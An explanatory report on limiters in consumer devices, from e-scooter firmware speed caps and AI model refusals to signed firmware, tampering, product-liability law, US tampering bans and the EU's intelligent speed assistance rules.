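# Limiters in consumer AI devices: how they work and who keeps them in place

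## What limiters in consumer AI devices are and how they work

A limiter is a control inside a device that stops or restricts something the device could otherwise do. Limiters are much older than electronics. From the seventeenth century, windmills used spinning weights to regulate the gap and pressure between their millstones, and steam engines later used the same arrangement to hold a steady speed. Consumer AI devices have many more kinds of limiters. A manufacturer may design a car to resist speeding, or a toy to steer a child's questions away from certain subjects.

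A device has a limiter only if it could otherwise do more than it does. A child's tricycle that can't reach 40 km/h has no limiter, because it isn't capable of that speed in the first place. An electric scooter has one if its motor could reach 40 km/h but stops pulling at 25, and sooner or later somebody will want the extra speed.

A governor is a limiter that holds a measured quantity, such as speed or force, below a set value. Many limiters are not governors, such as one that stops a toy from discussing knives. That limiter is harder to check because no instrument measures whether a conversation was suitable for a six-year-old, whereas anyone with a speed gun can test a 25 km/h cap.

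Limiters also differ in whether users may override them. The user may overrule or switch off an overridable limiter, but the maker designs a hard limiter to prevent this. "Hard" describes the maker's intention, so a limiter designed this way is still hard, though bad, if users can easily defeat it.

### Sensing, deciding, acting

A limiter needs a sensor, a rule to apply to the sensor's reading, and a part that carries out the result. On a rental scooter capped at 25 km/h, a sensor measures how fast the wheel turns. A rule in the firmware, the software stored in a device that runs its hardware, compares the measured speed with the cap. The motor controller then supplies more or less power depending on the result.

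Suppose the rider pushes the throttle all the way. At 15 km/h the limiter has no effect, so the motor gets full power. As the speed nears 25 km/h the controller reduces the power, and at 25 km/h it supplies only enough to hold that speed. Because this limiter acts through the motor, a steep hill could still carry the scooter past 25 km/h unless the controller can also brake.

The AI in a limiter usually handles the sensing. *Design of the Secure Smart Scooter with Automatic Lane Detection* (Ghaeini and Tippenhauer, 2026) describes a prototype with a camera that classifies the surface ahead as a pedestrian, cycle or car lane. The main computer then caps the speed at 6, 15 or 45 km/h respectively, and the scooter changes speed over two seconds to avoid throwing the rider. The rule is still simple, but it now depends on how an image is classified. If the camera mistakes a pavement for a cycle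 lane, the cap will be 15 km/h among pedestrians, even if every other part works perfectly. The paper does not address the camera's accuracy.

South Korean law has limited e-scooters to 25 km/h since May 2021 and requires rental operators to enforce the limit with firmware governors. Swing, the country's largest scooter rental company, still offered three modes: Economy (about 20 km/h), Standard (about 25) and Turbo, which could exceed 25. Choi, Yoo and Lee (2026), in *Do E-Scooter Speed Governance Policies Reduce Harsh Acceleration and Deceleration?*, studied 19.5 million Swing trips from 2023. The three modes used the same motor, battery, chassis and brakes, and differed only in the firmware cap. Riders chose Turbo for 52.3% of trips. In December 2023, after guidance from regulators, Swing withdrew Turbo in all 52 of its cities, and Turbo's share of trips fell from 54.6% to 1.4% within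 a month.

A firmware governor keeps a scooter under the limit only while the firmware enforces it. Choi and colleagues go too far when they write that a governor makes going over the limit "physically impossible", since the same scooters went over it all year in Turbo mode.

The study also tested whether the cap made people ride more gently. Turbo trips averaged 0.48 harsh accelerations, Standard trips 0.23 and Economy trips 0.02. After Turbo was withdrawn, trips with harsh acceleration or braking became less common, roughly as expected from the earlier data, and riders who lost Turbo did not compensate by riding more aggressively in the slower modes. But the study defines "harsh" as a change of more than 0.5 m/s² between readings about ten seconds apart, which means gaining or losing about 18 km/h. A scooter with a top speed near 20 km/h can hardly do that except from a standstill, so part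 of the improvement comes from the lower top speed itself rather than from gentler riding. The evidence on injuries is mixed. One of two Finnish studies that Choi and colleagues review found no reduction from a night-time cap in Tampere. The other reported that injuries per ride fell by roughly half in Helsinki, where the city's measures also included a ban on riding on weekend nights.

### Where a limiter can sit

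The scooter's cap sits in firmware, but limiters can also sit elsewhere in a device, and their location largely determines who can change them after sale. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems that act physically, divides such machines into four layers: physical parts, system software, decision-making algorithms and cloud services. Consumer devices have limiters in all four layers.

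The oldest place to put a limiter is in the mechanism itself. Some older mopeds had a spinning-weight governor that reduced engine power above a set speed. An owner with tools can alter a mechanical limiter, one machine at a time, but the maker can't change it without getting the machine back. Feng and colleagues call the physical layer the last line of defence against physical harm, since it still works when the software above it has failed.

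A limiter can also be built into a chip's circuits, where in practice nobody, including the maker, changes it after manufacture. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) judges it economically implausible for even attackers with specialised laboratories to physically edit chips by the thousand. The drawback is that a mistake in the circuits can't be corrected either.

Firmware is the usual compromise because the maker can revise it. But NIST, the US standards agency, points out that makers often install firmware permanently and that a device may never receive an update. The owner can change firmware only if the device accepts code from someone other than the maker.

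In a product with a conversational AI model, the limiter may be the model's trained behaviour. During training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it tends to decline certain requests. No line of code contains the rule, so nobody can read it the way an engineer can read a numeric limit. Only the model provider, the company that supplies the AI model, can change this behaviour. The provider is often not the company whose brand is on the product. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their parameters, run the models and retrain them. Ansari notes that nobody can recall or patch such a model after its release.

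Makers often also put a filter around the model, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Whoever runs the filter can change it, whether that is the product's maker, the model provider, or the owner if everything runs on the owner's computer. Filters check content, and Feng and colleagues stress that checking text does not establish whether a physical action is safe. For example, "Put the pan on the top shelf" is harmless as text, but it is unsafe for a robot to follow if the pan is full of hot oil.

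Finally, the limiter can sit on the maker's servers, so that the device needs approval from the server before it does certain things. The maker can then tighten or loosen the limit at any time without involving the owner, and the device contains no limiter for the owner to take apart. The limiter also lasts only as long as the server does.

### Signatures, updates and seals

A firmware limiter does little good if anyone can load different firmware. The standard protection is signed firmware, which the device accepts only if it carries the maker's cryptographic signature. The maker computes this signature from the firmware file using a secret private key. The device holds a matching public key, which can only check signatures, not produce them. If someone changes even one character of the file, such as a digit in the 25, the signature no longer matches.

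Secure boot checks firmware signatures as a device starts up. The code that does the checking must also be trustworthy, so the process begins with code that cannot change. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes how code fixed permanently in the chip uses an equally fixed public key to verify the signature on the next piece of firmware, and each piece then verifies the one after it. Arm, the chip designer, uses the term "trust anchor" for what the device relies on to recognise an approved signer. An old version of the firmware, perhaps with a weaker limiter, still carries a genuine signature, so some devices add rollback protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that these devices keep a version number in secure memory and run nothing older than that number permits.

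A signature proves who approved the firmware. It proves nothing about whether the limiter inside is any good, or whether there still is one.

A maker can add, repair, weaken or remove a limiter on devices already sold by sending them new software, called a remote update. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, lists making a device "behave differently in an already-deployed context" among the purposes of updates. Before installing an update, the device checks that it comes from an author the device accepts, is intact, is meant for that model and is newer than the installed software.

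That list does not include the owner's consent. Moran expects connected household devices to update without involving the user, though a device may sometimes ask for confirmation for safety reasons. Moran expects other devices to respect the user's preferences. An earlier draft, the IETF's *A Firmware Update Architecture for IoT* (2020), allows the manufacturer to keep full control of the process. For computers, TechTarget describes the manufacturer vouching for an update and the owner authorising it. So whether a buyer has a say when a limiter changes depends a good deal on how engineers classify the product.

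Signatures protect the software, while the physical device needs other measures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes several that people tend to lump together as "tamper-proofing". A sturdy enclosure makes interference difficult. A sensor can detect that someone has opened the case, and the device can respond, for instance by locking itself. A tamper-evident seal leaves a mark that an inspector would see, but doesn't prevent tampering. The paper is about AI chips in data centres, where inspections are at least conceivable, whereas nobody inspects the seals on devices in people's homes. Regenscheid's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018), written for NIST, adds recovery to protection and detection, so that a device can return to a good state after an unauthorised change.

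### Why the owner is the hard case

All these defences work much better against a remote user than against an owner. Someone who uses an AI model over the internet can only send requests, and the company can log them, slow them down or close the account. An owner physically has the limiter, and can work on it offline with nobody watching, fail many times without penalty, and buy a second unit after ruining the first.

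Security researchers call this the man-at-the-end problem. Collberg, in *Engineering Code Obfuscation*, gives the example of a household that tampers with its smart electricity meter to avoid paying. He concludes that designers must assume that "in time all assets will be compromised", so a defence can only delay attackers. No one can reliably say how long the delay will last. De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, report that the field has no universally accepted way to measure the strength of a protection. Buyers and regulators therefore have no agreed way to assess a claim that a limiter is "tamper-resistant".

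Designers sometimes leave physical tampering out of the threats they consider. Ghaeini and Tippenhauer, for example, exclude physical damage and assume that an attacker cannot attach external devices to the scooter. That assumption is hard to accept when the attacker is a private owner who can work on the scooter at home.

A limiter can be useful even if some people can defeat it. Ansari argues that protection need not be perfect if it makes getting round the control more expensive than complying with it. He is writing about AI data centres and treaties, but the same reasoning applies to consumer devices. Few people will spend a weekend trying to make a scooter go 5 km/h faster if they might break it. This deterrent weakens when a method can be copied. The first person to defeat a limiter may need skill and patience, but later users may need only a defeat device, which is a product or piece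 of software made to disable the limiter or feed it false information. Collberg proposes giving every user a differently protected version, so that a method that defeats one does not work on the others. If a maker instead ships identical firmware in a million units, a method that works on one can work on them all.

### Four ways a limiter stops working

Tampering means changing a device so that its limiter no longer works as the maker intended. Using an override that the maker provides isn't tampering, so Swing's riders weren't tampering when they picked Turbo mode from a menu.

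A limiter can also fail in ordinary use, without anyone trying to defeat it. A speed sensor may drift out of calibration, or an AI model may answer a question it declined the day before. The maker can also remove the limiter through an update or a change of policy, in which case the device is still working as designed. Finally, the maker may end support by stopping updates or shutting down the servers. A cap in firmware then stays in place, along with any flaws it had, while a limit that depended on a server may disappear, either alone or with the function it controlled.

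A single update can withdraw the limiter from every unit sold, whereas tampering by hand affects one device at a time. Signed firmware doesn't protect against such a withdrawal, because the update's signature is genuine. Most of the engineering described above addresses tampering, which is easy to mistake for the whole problem because it has a culprit.

### Questions to ask of any limiter

Five questions cover most of what matters about a limiter: where it sits, whom it protects, who can remove it, who would notice, and who is responsible for the harm. The scooter example shows why the answers are less obvious than they seem.

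An e-scooter's speed cap is set in firmware. It protects the rider and bystanders, people affected by a device who neither own nor use it. Those interests can conflict. Cicchino, Chaudhary and Solomon (2024), in *How are e-scooter speed limiter settings associated with user behavior?*, observed 2,004 riders in Washington, where the cap on shared scooters was 10 mph, and Austin, where it was 20 mph. Where there was no bike lane, Washington's riders were 51% more likely than Austin's to use the sidewalk. The lower cap may have put more scooters among pedestrians, though at lower speeds. Of the sidewalk riders, 17% in Washington were going 10 mph or faster, compared with 41% in Austin. Because the study compared only two cities, other local differences could explain some of that gap.

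Who can remove the speed cap and who would notice depend on who owns the scooter. A rental company controls its own fleet, and Swing's scooters recorded their speed about every ten seconds, so a scooter running too fast would show up in the data. A privately owned scooter may not send its speed data to anyone. The University of Queensland found that private riders' speeds rose by just over 1 km/h between 2022 and 2023, against about 0.25 km/h for riders of shared scooters. Tampering could explain the difference, but so could newer models or bolder riders, and roadside speed measurements can't show which.

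If a scooter doing 35 km/h hits a pedestrian, the people who may be held responsible include the rider, the person who altered the scooter, the shop that sold the defeat device and the maker. With an AI product, the model provider may be responsible too. The law may even treat someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a device after sale as its manufacturer.

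## The law on who must keep a limiter working after sale

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law requiring anyone to keep a limiter working for as long as a device is in use, but several laws cover part of this. Product-liability law makes companies pay for harm caused by unsafe products, which gives makers a reason to maintain their limiters. Some other laws require makers to send security updates, and others punish people who disable particular controls. Most of these laws are lenient toward private owners, but not all.

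### Liability while the maker keeps control

The main EU law is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that first go on the market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive it replaces still covers earlier ones. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products first marketed on that day covered by neither directive. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

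Under the new directive, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A speed cap in firmware can therefore be defective, just as a brake can. If the fault is in the device's AI model, the model provider can be liable as the maker of a component, alongside the company that sells the device under its name.

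Bystanders can claim under the directive because it protects any natural person who suffers damage. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. Someone secretly filmed through smart glasses with a covered warning light would usually have no claim under it, however badly the limiter had failed, and would have to rely on privacy law.

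Makers have traditionally had a defence if a defect arose after the product left their hands. The biggest change for limiters is that the new directive narrows this defence. *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (Wagner, 2024) describes the directive as loosening the strict focus on the moment of sale to account for makers' continued control. A maker loses the defence if the defect comes from software within its control, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The ability to supply updates is enough to count as control.

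If a maker sends out an update that raises a scooter's cap from 25 to 35 km/h and makes the scooter unsafe, it can't avoid liability by showing that the scooter was safe when sold. The same is true if the maker learns that the speed sensor reads low and never sends a fix, although the directive does not order it to send one. If the maker does send a fix and the owner never installs it, the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) treat the failure to install it as beyond the maker's control.

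The law is less clear when the maker closes its update servers. The maker might argue that it no longer has control because it can no longer supply updates. The wording leaves room for this argument, but a court may well reject it, since accepting it would reward a company for abandoning its customers. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

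It is also unsettled whether a limiter is defective if owners can easily defeat it. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and the recitals, as published by the Council of the EU, extend this to some misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration or the behaviour of children. Deliberately removing a speed cap is unlike either example. A claim that the limiter was defective would be stronger if the maker knew that a copyable method of defeating it was circulating and chose not to block it with an update.

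### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

A manufacturer's liability can also fall on anyone else who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it commercially. A shop that buys used scooters, removes their caps and resells them could be liable in this way. A private owner who alters a scooter and rides it would not be, because the owner isn't supplying it to anyone.

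It is less clear whether a repairer who alters a customer's scooter and hands it back is liable. The repairer is in business, but it is doubtful whether returning a scooter to its owner counts as supplying it. The recitals exempt repairers whose work does not amount to a substantial modification, which suggests that the drafters thought other repairers might be liable. But the article itself applies only if the modifier makes the product available on the market or puts it into service.

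Whether a change is "substantial" depends first on product-safety law, such as the EU Machinery Regulation for machines. Where safety law sets no threshold, the European Union's directive requires that the change create, alter or increase a hazard, which removing a speed cap plainly does. The change must also affect the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee. A careful maker will have noted in that assessment that owners may try to remove the cap, which weakens the case for treating the person who removes it as the new manufacturer.

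### Updates and the AI supply chain

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires makers of products with digital elements to deal with security flaws, including by sending updates, throughout a support period. This period must last at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Security updates must normally be free. Makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The Act does not cover cars that fall under EU type-approval rules.

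These duties concern security, so they protect a limiter mainly against outsiders. If a stranger could switch off a scooter's speed cap over Bluetooth, the maker would have to fix the flaw. But the Act requires protection against changes "not authorised by the user", and an owner who removes the cap has authorised the change. A maker could therefore comply fully with the Act and still sell a scooter whose owner can easily remove the cap.

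Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a company that puts its name on a high-risk AI system, or substantially modifies one, takes over the provider's duties. A company also takes on these duties if it gives another AI system a new purpose that makes that system high-risk. The original provider no longer counts as the system's provider, but generally must still share information and cooperate. The Act has separate rules for people who modify general-purpose models.

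An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. Many consumer devices will never be high-risk, so Article 25 will not apply to them. Where it does apply, it sets out who must do the compliance work, but an injured person would still have to seek compensation under other laws.

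### The alteration defence in the United States

American product-liability law comes mostly from state courts. Makers sued under it often argue that somebody altered the product after sale. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of American law, sellers are strictly liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". States disagree about whether the maker is still liable if it could have foreseen the change.

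New York law favours makers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had altered the safety gate on a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The state's highest court rejected the design claim against the machine's maker, holding that makers are not responsible for alterations that destroy a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

The same court later narrowed this protection. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it let a claim proceed because of evidence that a forklift's maker had designed it to be usable without its overhead guard. That reasoning could matter for limiters that users can override. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost a hand in a meat grinder after someone had removed its guard. The court held that the maker could still be liable for failing to warn about the danger of using the grinder without the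 guard, even if the alteration defeated a design claim.

New Jersey's Supreme Court took a different approach in *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), holding that a maker may remain liable for a badly designed product after someone alters it, if the alteration was foreseeable. This seems the better rule for limiters. If a maker knows that thousands of customers disable a safety feature and could cheaply make that harder, it is strange to treat each case as unforeseeable. The injured person must still prove that the design was bad, and showing that the alteration was foreseeable is not enough to do so.

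The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, is one of two proposals that would write a version of the foreseeability rule into statute for AI. It would make developers strictly liable for defective AI systems, including those built into hardware, but not for harm "solely caused by" a substantial modification. A change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it, so a developer who should have expected owners to remove a limiter could not use this defence.

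The bill would also apply to owners. It treats anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes, as a "deployer", and a deployer who makes a substantial modification becomes liable as a developer. The definition of "developer" needs work, though, because it includes a person who "owns" an AI system for personal use, which taken literally covers every buyer.

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. It would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless the developer proves that someone else altered the model unforeseeably and that the alteration caused the harm. This exception would not cover changes that the developer should have known releasing the model would enable. Courts would also consider whether the safeguards were reasonably resistant to removal.

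*Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary, describes the bill as covering only general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill itself defines a frontier model by what it can do and sets no computing threshold, so it could apply to more developers than the summary suggests. Under either definition, the bill would exclude a scooter camera that only recognises lanes, but it might cover a toy that runs on a large general-purpose model.

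### Two American bans on tampering

Unlike liability law, which applies after someone is hurt, a tampering ban applies even if no one is. Two federal tampering bans differ sharply in who must follow them.

The U.S. vehicle-safety rule, *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (49 U.S.C. 30122, 2023), prohibits makers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment that a vehicle carries to comply with a federal safety standard. It does not mention owners. In a letter of March 2002, the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, confirmed that people who modify their own vehicles are not subject to the ban, though state law may stop them. The ban applies to repairers even when they are following the owner's instructions, and the agency counts customisers as repairers. The rule does not cover a limiter that a maker adds voluntarily, because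 no federal standard required it.

The rule also allows exceptions. NHTSA's *Make Inoperative Exemptions; Retrofit On-Off Switches for Air Bags* let owners request a switch to turn off an airbag if they certified that they or another user of the vehicle belonged to a group at risk of serious injury from it. This meant they didn't have to ask a mechanic to break the law.

The Clean Air Act's ban is broader. After a vehicle is sold, it applies to "any person" who knowingly removes or disables the emission controls, according to *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a report by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The Act also forbids causing such tampering, so an owner can't avoid the ban by paying someone else to do it. A separate clause bans making, selling or installing defeat devices. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty for each act of tampering was $48,192 for manufacturers and dealers,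 and $4,819 for individuals.

Federal law leaves owners free to disable their brakes and headlights, even though these protect other people as well as those in the car. So the fact that airbags protect the people in the car while emission controls protect everyone else doesn't fully explain why the law treats the two differently.

### How the ban fared with diesel pickups

The EPA report is useful evidence of what happens when the law strictly bans removing a limiter that many owners dislike. EPA staff estimated how many large diesel pickups had all their emission controls removed between 2009 and 2019. They used sales records from companies they had investigated, rather than inspecting trucks on the road, and counted each sale of software made for such trucks as one truck. This assumption is reasonable because sellers generally locked each copy to a single vehicle, though some buyers may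 never have used the software.

This count came to 352,109 trucks. Some distributors had sold only part of a product's total, so the staff assumed that each set of their records covered 25, 50 or 75% of sales and scaled up. That raised the estimate to 557,478, about 15% of the diesel pickups of that size that had left the factory with the controls. More than a third of the final figure comes from rough guesses about market share. But the estimate leaves out 12 product lines that the staff knew about but had no sales data for, as well as trucks whose owners had tampered only partly.

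The agency warned that the figure is not an estimate of tampering nationwide, and outsiders cannot check it because the agency did not publish the underlying records. Even without extrapolation, the count is very large for conduct that was illegal throughout. About half the tampering happened before a truck was more than three years old, so these were mostly not owners trying to keep an old truck running.

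Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog. In tests, a fully stripped truck emitted 30 to 300 times as much of them as a legal truck. The agency expected the altered trucks to emit an extra 570,000 tons over their remaining lives, as much as adding more than nine million legal trucks to the roads.

Although the ban covers owners, federal officials mostly pursued the businesses that made, sold and installed defeat devices. The EPA made these devices a national enforcement priority from 2020 to 2023. National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) counts 189 completed cases, only 17 of them criminal, and over $61 million in penalties. Pursuing sellers makes sense because one seller can supply thousands of owners, but it left individual owners at little risk of being penalized.

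### Federal enforcement since 2025

The ban is still law, but the federal government has become much less willing to enforce it. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling emission controls. In January 2026 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to stop bringing criminal charges over defeat devices and to drop pending cases. According to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*, the order rested on an untested theory that such violations are only civil offences, although career prosecutors and EPA lawyers had concluded otherwise.

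In July 2026 Trump pardoned nine more people. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel 'defeat devices' raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) reports that one pardon involved a business that had taken in $4.3 million over two years by remotely disabling trucks' pollution monitoring, for up to $4,500 a truck. Its owner had received four months in prison and a $25,000 fine.

The Justice Department says it will continue to bring civil cases. According to the National Law Review analysis, many states have their own bans, and a later administration could prosecute violations committed now because the statute of limitations is five years. Criminal cases were always a small share of enforcement, but the threat of prison can deter a profitable seller who could treat a fine as a business cost.

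The EPA has also turned against a limiter that helps enforce the emission rules. Many newer diesel trucks need a fluid that breaks down nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. If the fluid runs out or the system detects a fault, the engine's software reduces the truck's power or speed until someone fixes the problem. The industry calls this a derate. In August 2025 the agency urged makers to soften derates on existing trucks through software updates. In July 2026 its head, Lee Zeldin, proposed to roll back parts of the previous administration's truck rules (Merino, 2026, *Zeldin proposes rolling back Biden-era truck emissions rules*). The proposal would remove derates altogether.

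Eight environmental groups object to the proposal in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026). They calculate that if 2% of heavy road vehicles ran without the fluid, the extra pollution would cause between 16,200 and 37,300 premature deaths from 2027 to 2055. The 2% is an assumption, and the groups are campaigning against the proposal. Still, they say the EPA did not estimate the added pollution, which is a serious omission in a proposal to remove the main penalty for running without the fluid.

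### The owner's case and the bystander's

Some owners tamper to get more power or better mileage, and others because they are tired of repairs. Lewie Pugh, of a trade association for independent truckers, told the EPA in 2022 that his 2012 truck had spent more time in the shop than his previous four trucks combined. Land Line's *EPA doubles down on DEF overhaul, demands data from manufacturers* quotes him as saying he paid $6,000 each time the truck needed a new particulate-filter system. A derate caused by a faulty sensor is serious for an owner whose income depends on the truck.

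Supporters of a right to repair argue that buyers should be able to fix a device, or choose who fixes it, without the maker's permission. An EU directive that has applied since 31 July 2026 bars makers of certain products, including washing machines and smartphones, from using contracts, hardware or software to obstruct repair unless they have a legitimate and objective reason. In February 2026 the EPA issued guidance supporting farmers' right to repair the emission systems on their own diesel equipment.

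In American copyright law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and firmware is usually copyrighted. The law can therefore give the lock on a speed cap the same protection as the lock that keeps cheap ink out of a printer, although only the lock on the speed cap protects anyone's safety.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks. The current set, from October 2024, lets people break locks to diagnose, maintain and repair many consumer devices. For these devices, repair means restoring the original specifications, so it does not include removing a working limiter. The vehicle exemption also covers lawful modifications, but it is not a defence under safety or emissions law. The exemptions do not permit the sale of lock-breaking tools,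 so a person may be allowed to make a repair but have no lawful way to buy the tool for it.

The case for limiting owners' freedom is that their choices also affect other people. A trucker who strips out the emission controls saves money, while everyone along the road breathes the exhaust. Similarly, a rider who removes a scooter's speed cap puts pedestrians at risk. Owning a device gives someone a strong claim to keep it working and a fairly strong claim to risk their own safety, but no comparable claim to endanger strangers.

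The law can in principle protect repair and still ban the removal of limiters that protect other people, but the access someone needs to clear a fault after a repair may also let them clear it without repairing anything. Makers have noticed this risk. Schaeffer (2023), writing for a group that represents diesel manufacturers, attached the EPA's tampering report to his testimony on a Maryland repair bill, *Regarding House Bill HB0712 Consumer Protection, Right to Repair*. The risk is real, but makers also earn money when customers must use authorised repairers, so their safety warnings need checking case by case.

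Hughes (2026) argues in *Trump Claims 'Right To Repair' Victory* that federal regulators' "right to repair" measure was really an attempt to weaken California's emissions regulator.

### One disabled limiter under each law

Suppose an owner pays a repairer to disable the 25 km/h cap on an electric scooter, then hits a pedestrian at 35 km/h and breaks her leg.

The rider is the easiest person to hold responsible. In both Europe and the United States, the pedestrian can sue the rider under ordinary negligence law, and riding too fast among pedestrians is a good example of carelessness. She could also sue the repairer, who should have known what the change was for. She may have difficulty collecting damages from the rider, since a private rider may have neither savings nor insurance.

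Under the EU's new product-liability rules, the rider is not a manufacturer. The repairer might be one if a court decides that returning the altered scooter counts as supplying it. The maker is liable only if the scooter was itself defective, for instance because the maker had ignored a widely known way of defeating the cap. If the pedestrian can prove the defect, the maker can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the repairer. If the rider had been hurt instead, a court could have reduced the compensation because of the rider's own fault.

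She could not claim compensation under the Cyber Resilience Act. But if the scooter did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, a court would presume it defective under the product-liability rules, and the maker would have to prove otherwise. The AI Act probably would not apply, since an ordinary speed cap is not a high-risk AI system.

In New York, the alteration would probably defeat a design claim against the maker. A failure-to-warn claim would be possible but weak, because a warning would be unlikely to have stopped a rider who had paid to go faster. In New Jersey, the maker could still lose if the tampering was foreseeable and the design was poor. If the AI LEAD Act became law, it would matter only if the limiter used AI, and even then it would be unclear whether the owner or the repairer had "made" the modification. The Future of Life Institute's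 bill would not cover a scooter.

The federal tampering bans do not apply to this device. If it were a car and a federal safety standard required the limiter, the repairer would have broken the law but the owner would not. If the limiter were a truck's emission control, both would have broken the law. In either case, any civil penalty would go to the government, and the injured person would still have to sue for compensation.

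She would also have to show that the cap was off. That may be hard with a private scooter, since its owner could restore the cap before anyone examines it. EU courts can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence once her claim is plausible, but that helps only if the maker has any.

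## Speed limiters and driver monitoring in cars

In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car in the city to have a governor that limited it to 25 mph. The city had capped cars at 8 mph in the business district by 1917, but they were soon killing more than 100 people a year in the city, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against the governor because they feared nobody would pay for a fast car limited to 25 mph, the historian Peter Norton writes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). Voters rejected the proposal by a wide margin that November.

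A century later, the European Union requires a much milder device in every new car, and some American states order drivers convicted of dangerous speeding to use a stricter one.

### How Europe's speed assistance works

The EU has required a device called intelligent speed assistance in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. Older cars don't need it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) contains the detailed rules.

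The system first has to work out the speed limit. A camera reads the road signs, and most systems also use satellite positioning to look up the road on a digital map. The map helps where no sign shows a number, such as at the edge of a town where a default limit begins, but it can be out of date, for instance at roadworks, and there the camera helps. In good conditions the system must recognise a numbered sign within two seconds of passing it.

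To pass the road test, a system must identify the correct speed limit over 90% or more of the whole route, and its score may not fall below 80% on any of three types of road. If the limit shown is only a guess, the dashboard must display a question mark beside it.

Next the car compares its speed with that limit and responds if the driver is going too fast. Carmakers can choose between four responses:

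- a flashing symbol, followed by a sound
- a flashing symbol, followed by a vibrating or stiffer accelerator pedal
- a stiffer pedal alone
- speed control, which reduces the engine's power.

On a 50 km/h street, the regulation requires the symbol to start flashing within a second and a half. If the driver holds 52 km/h, the sound follows after six seconds, and at 65 km/h it follows after three. The sound may last no more than five seconds, because the drafters wanted to avoid annoying people. Once it stops, it doesn't start again until something changes, such as the car slowing to below the limit or entering a road with a lower one, so a driver who ignores it can keep speeding on the same street without hearing it again.

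Only the speed-control version is a governor in the ordinary sense, since a beep doesn't restrict anything. The driver can still override the speed control by pressing the pedal harder, and the regulation forbids makers from requiring the driver to push it to the floor unless the driver has chosen that setting. The control resumes when the speed falls to the limit, when the limit drops, or when the driver has kept their foot off the pedal for more than six seconds.

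The driver can also turn the whole system off, but it comes back on the next time someone starts the car. The manufacturer may make this depend on the driver's door having been opened. Owners who hate the system have to switch it off on every trip, so those who hardly notice it will probably leave it on. The regulation relies on this extra effort to keep the system in use. Owners have little reason to tamper with it, because they would only save themselves a button press each time.

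Perhaps for that reason, the rules on tampering are light. The maker must tell the testing body, in confidence, how it protects the system against "simple unauthorised modification". It doesn't have to do this if inspectors have a second way of checking that the system works. At periodic roadworthiness tests, inspectors must be able to check the warning light and, where the car's electronics allow it, whether the software is intact.

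The rules on upkeep are much stronger. The carmaker must keep the system's recognition of speed limits reliable for at least 14 years after building the car, a duty that very few limiters carry. It must also provide map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. After that, it must still keep the system reliable but may charge owners a reasonable fee for the updates this requires. Owners of older cars may not want to pay to update a system that beeps at them.

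### Effects on speed, and how many drivers switch it off

The version that cuts engine power has the best evidence. Frank Lai and Oliver Carsten of the University of Leeds analysed British trials in which 79 drivers each used a car with an overridable speed limiter for several months, with inactive periods before and after. The limiter mainly removed the highest speeds. But the drivers who most wanted to speed were among those who overrode it most, so a voluntary limiter is least effective for the drivers who especially need one.

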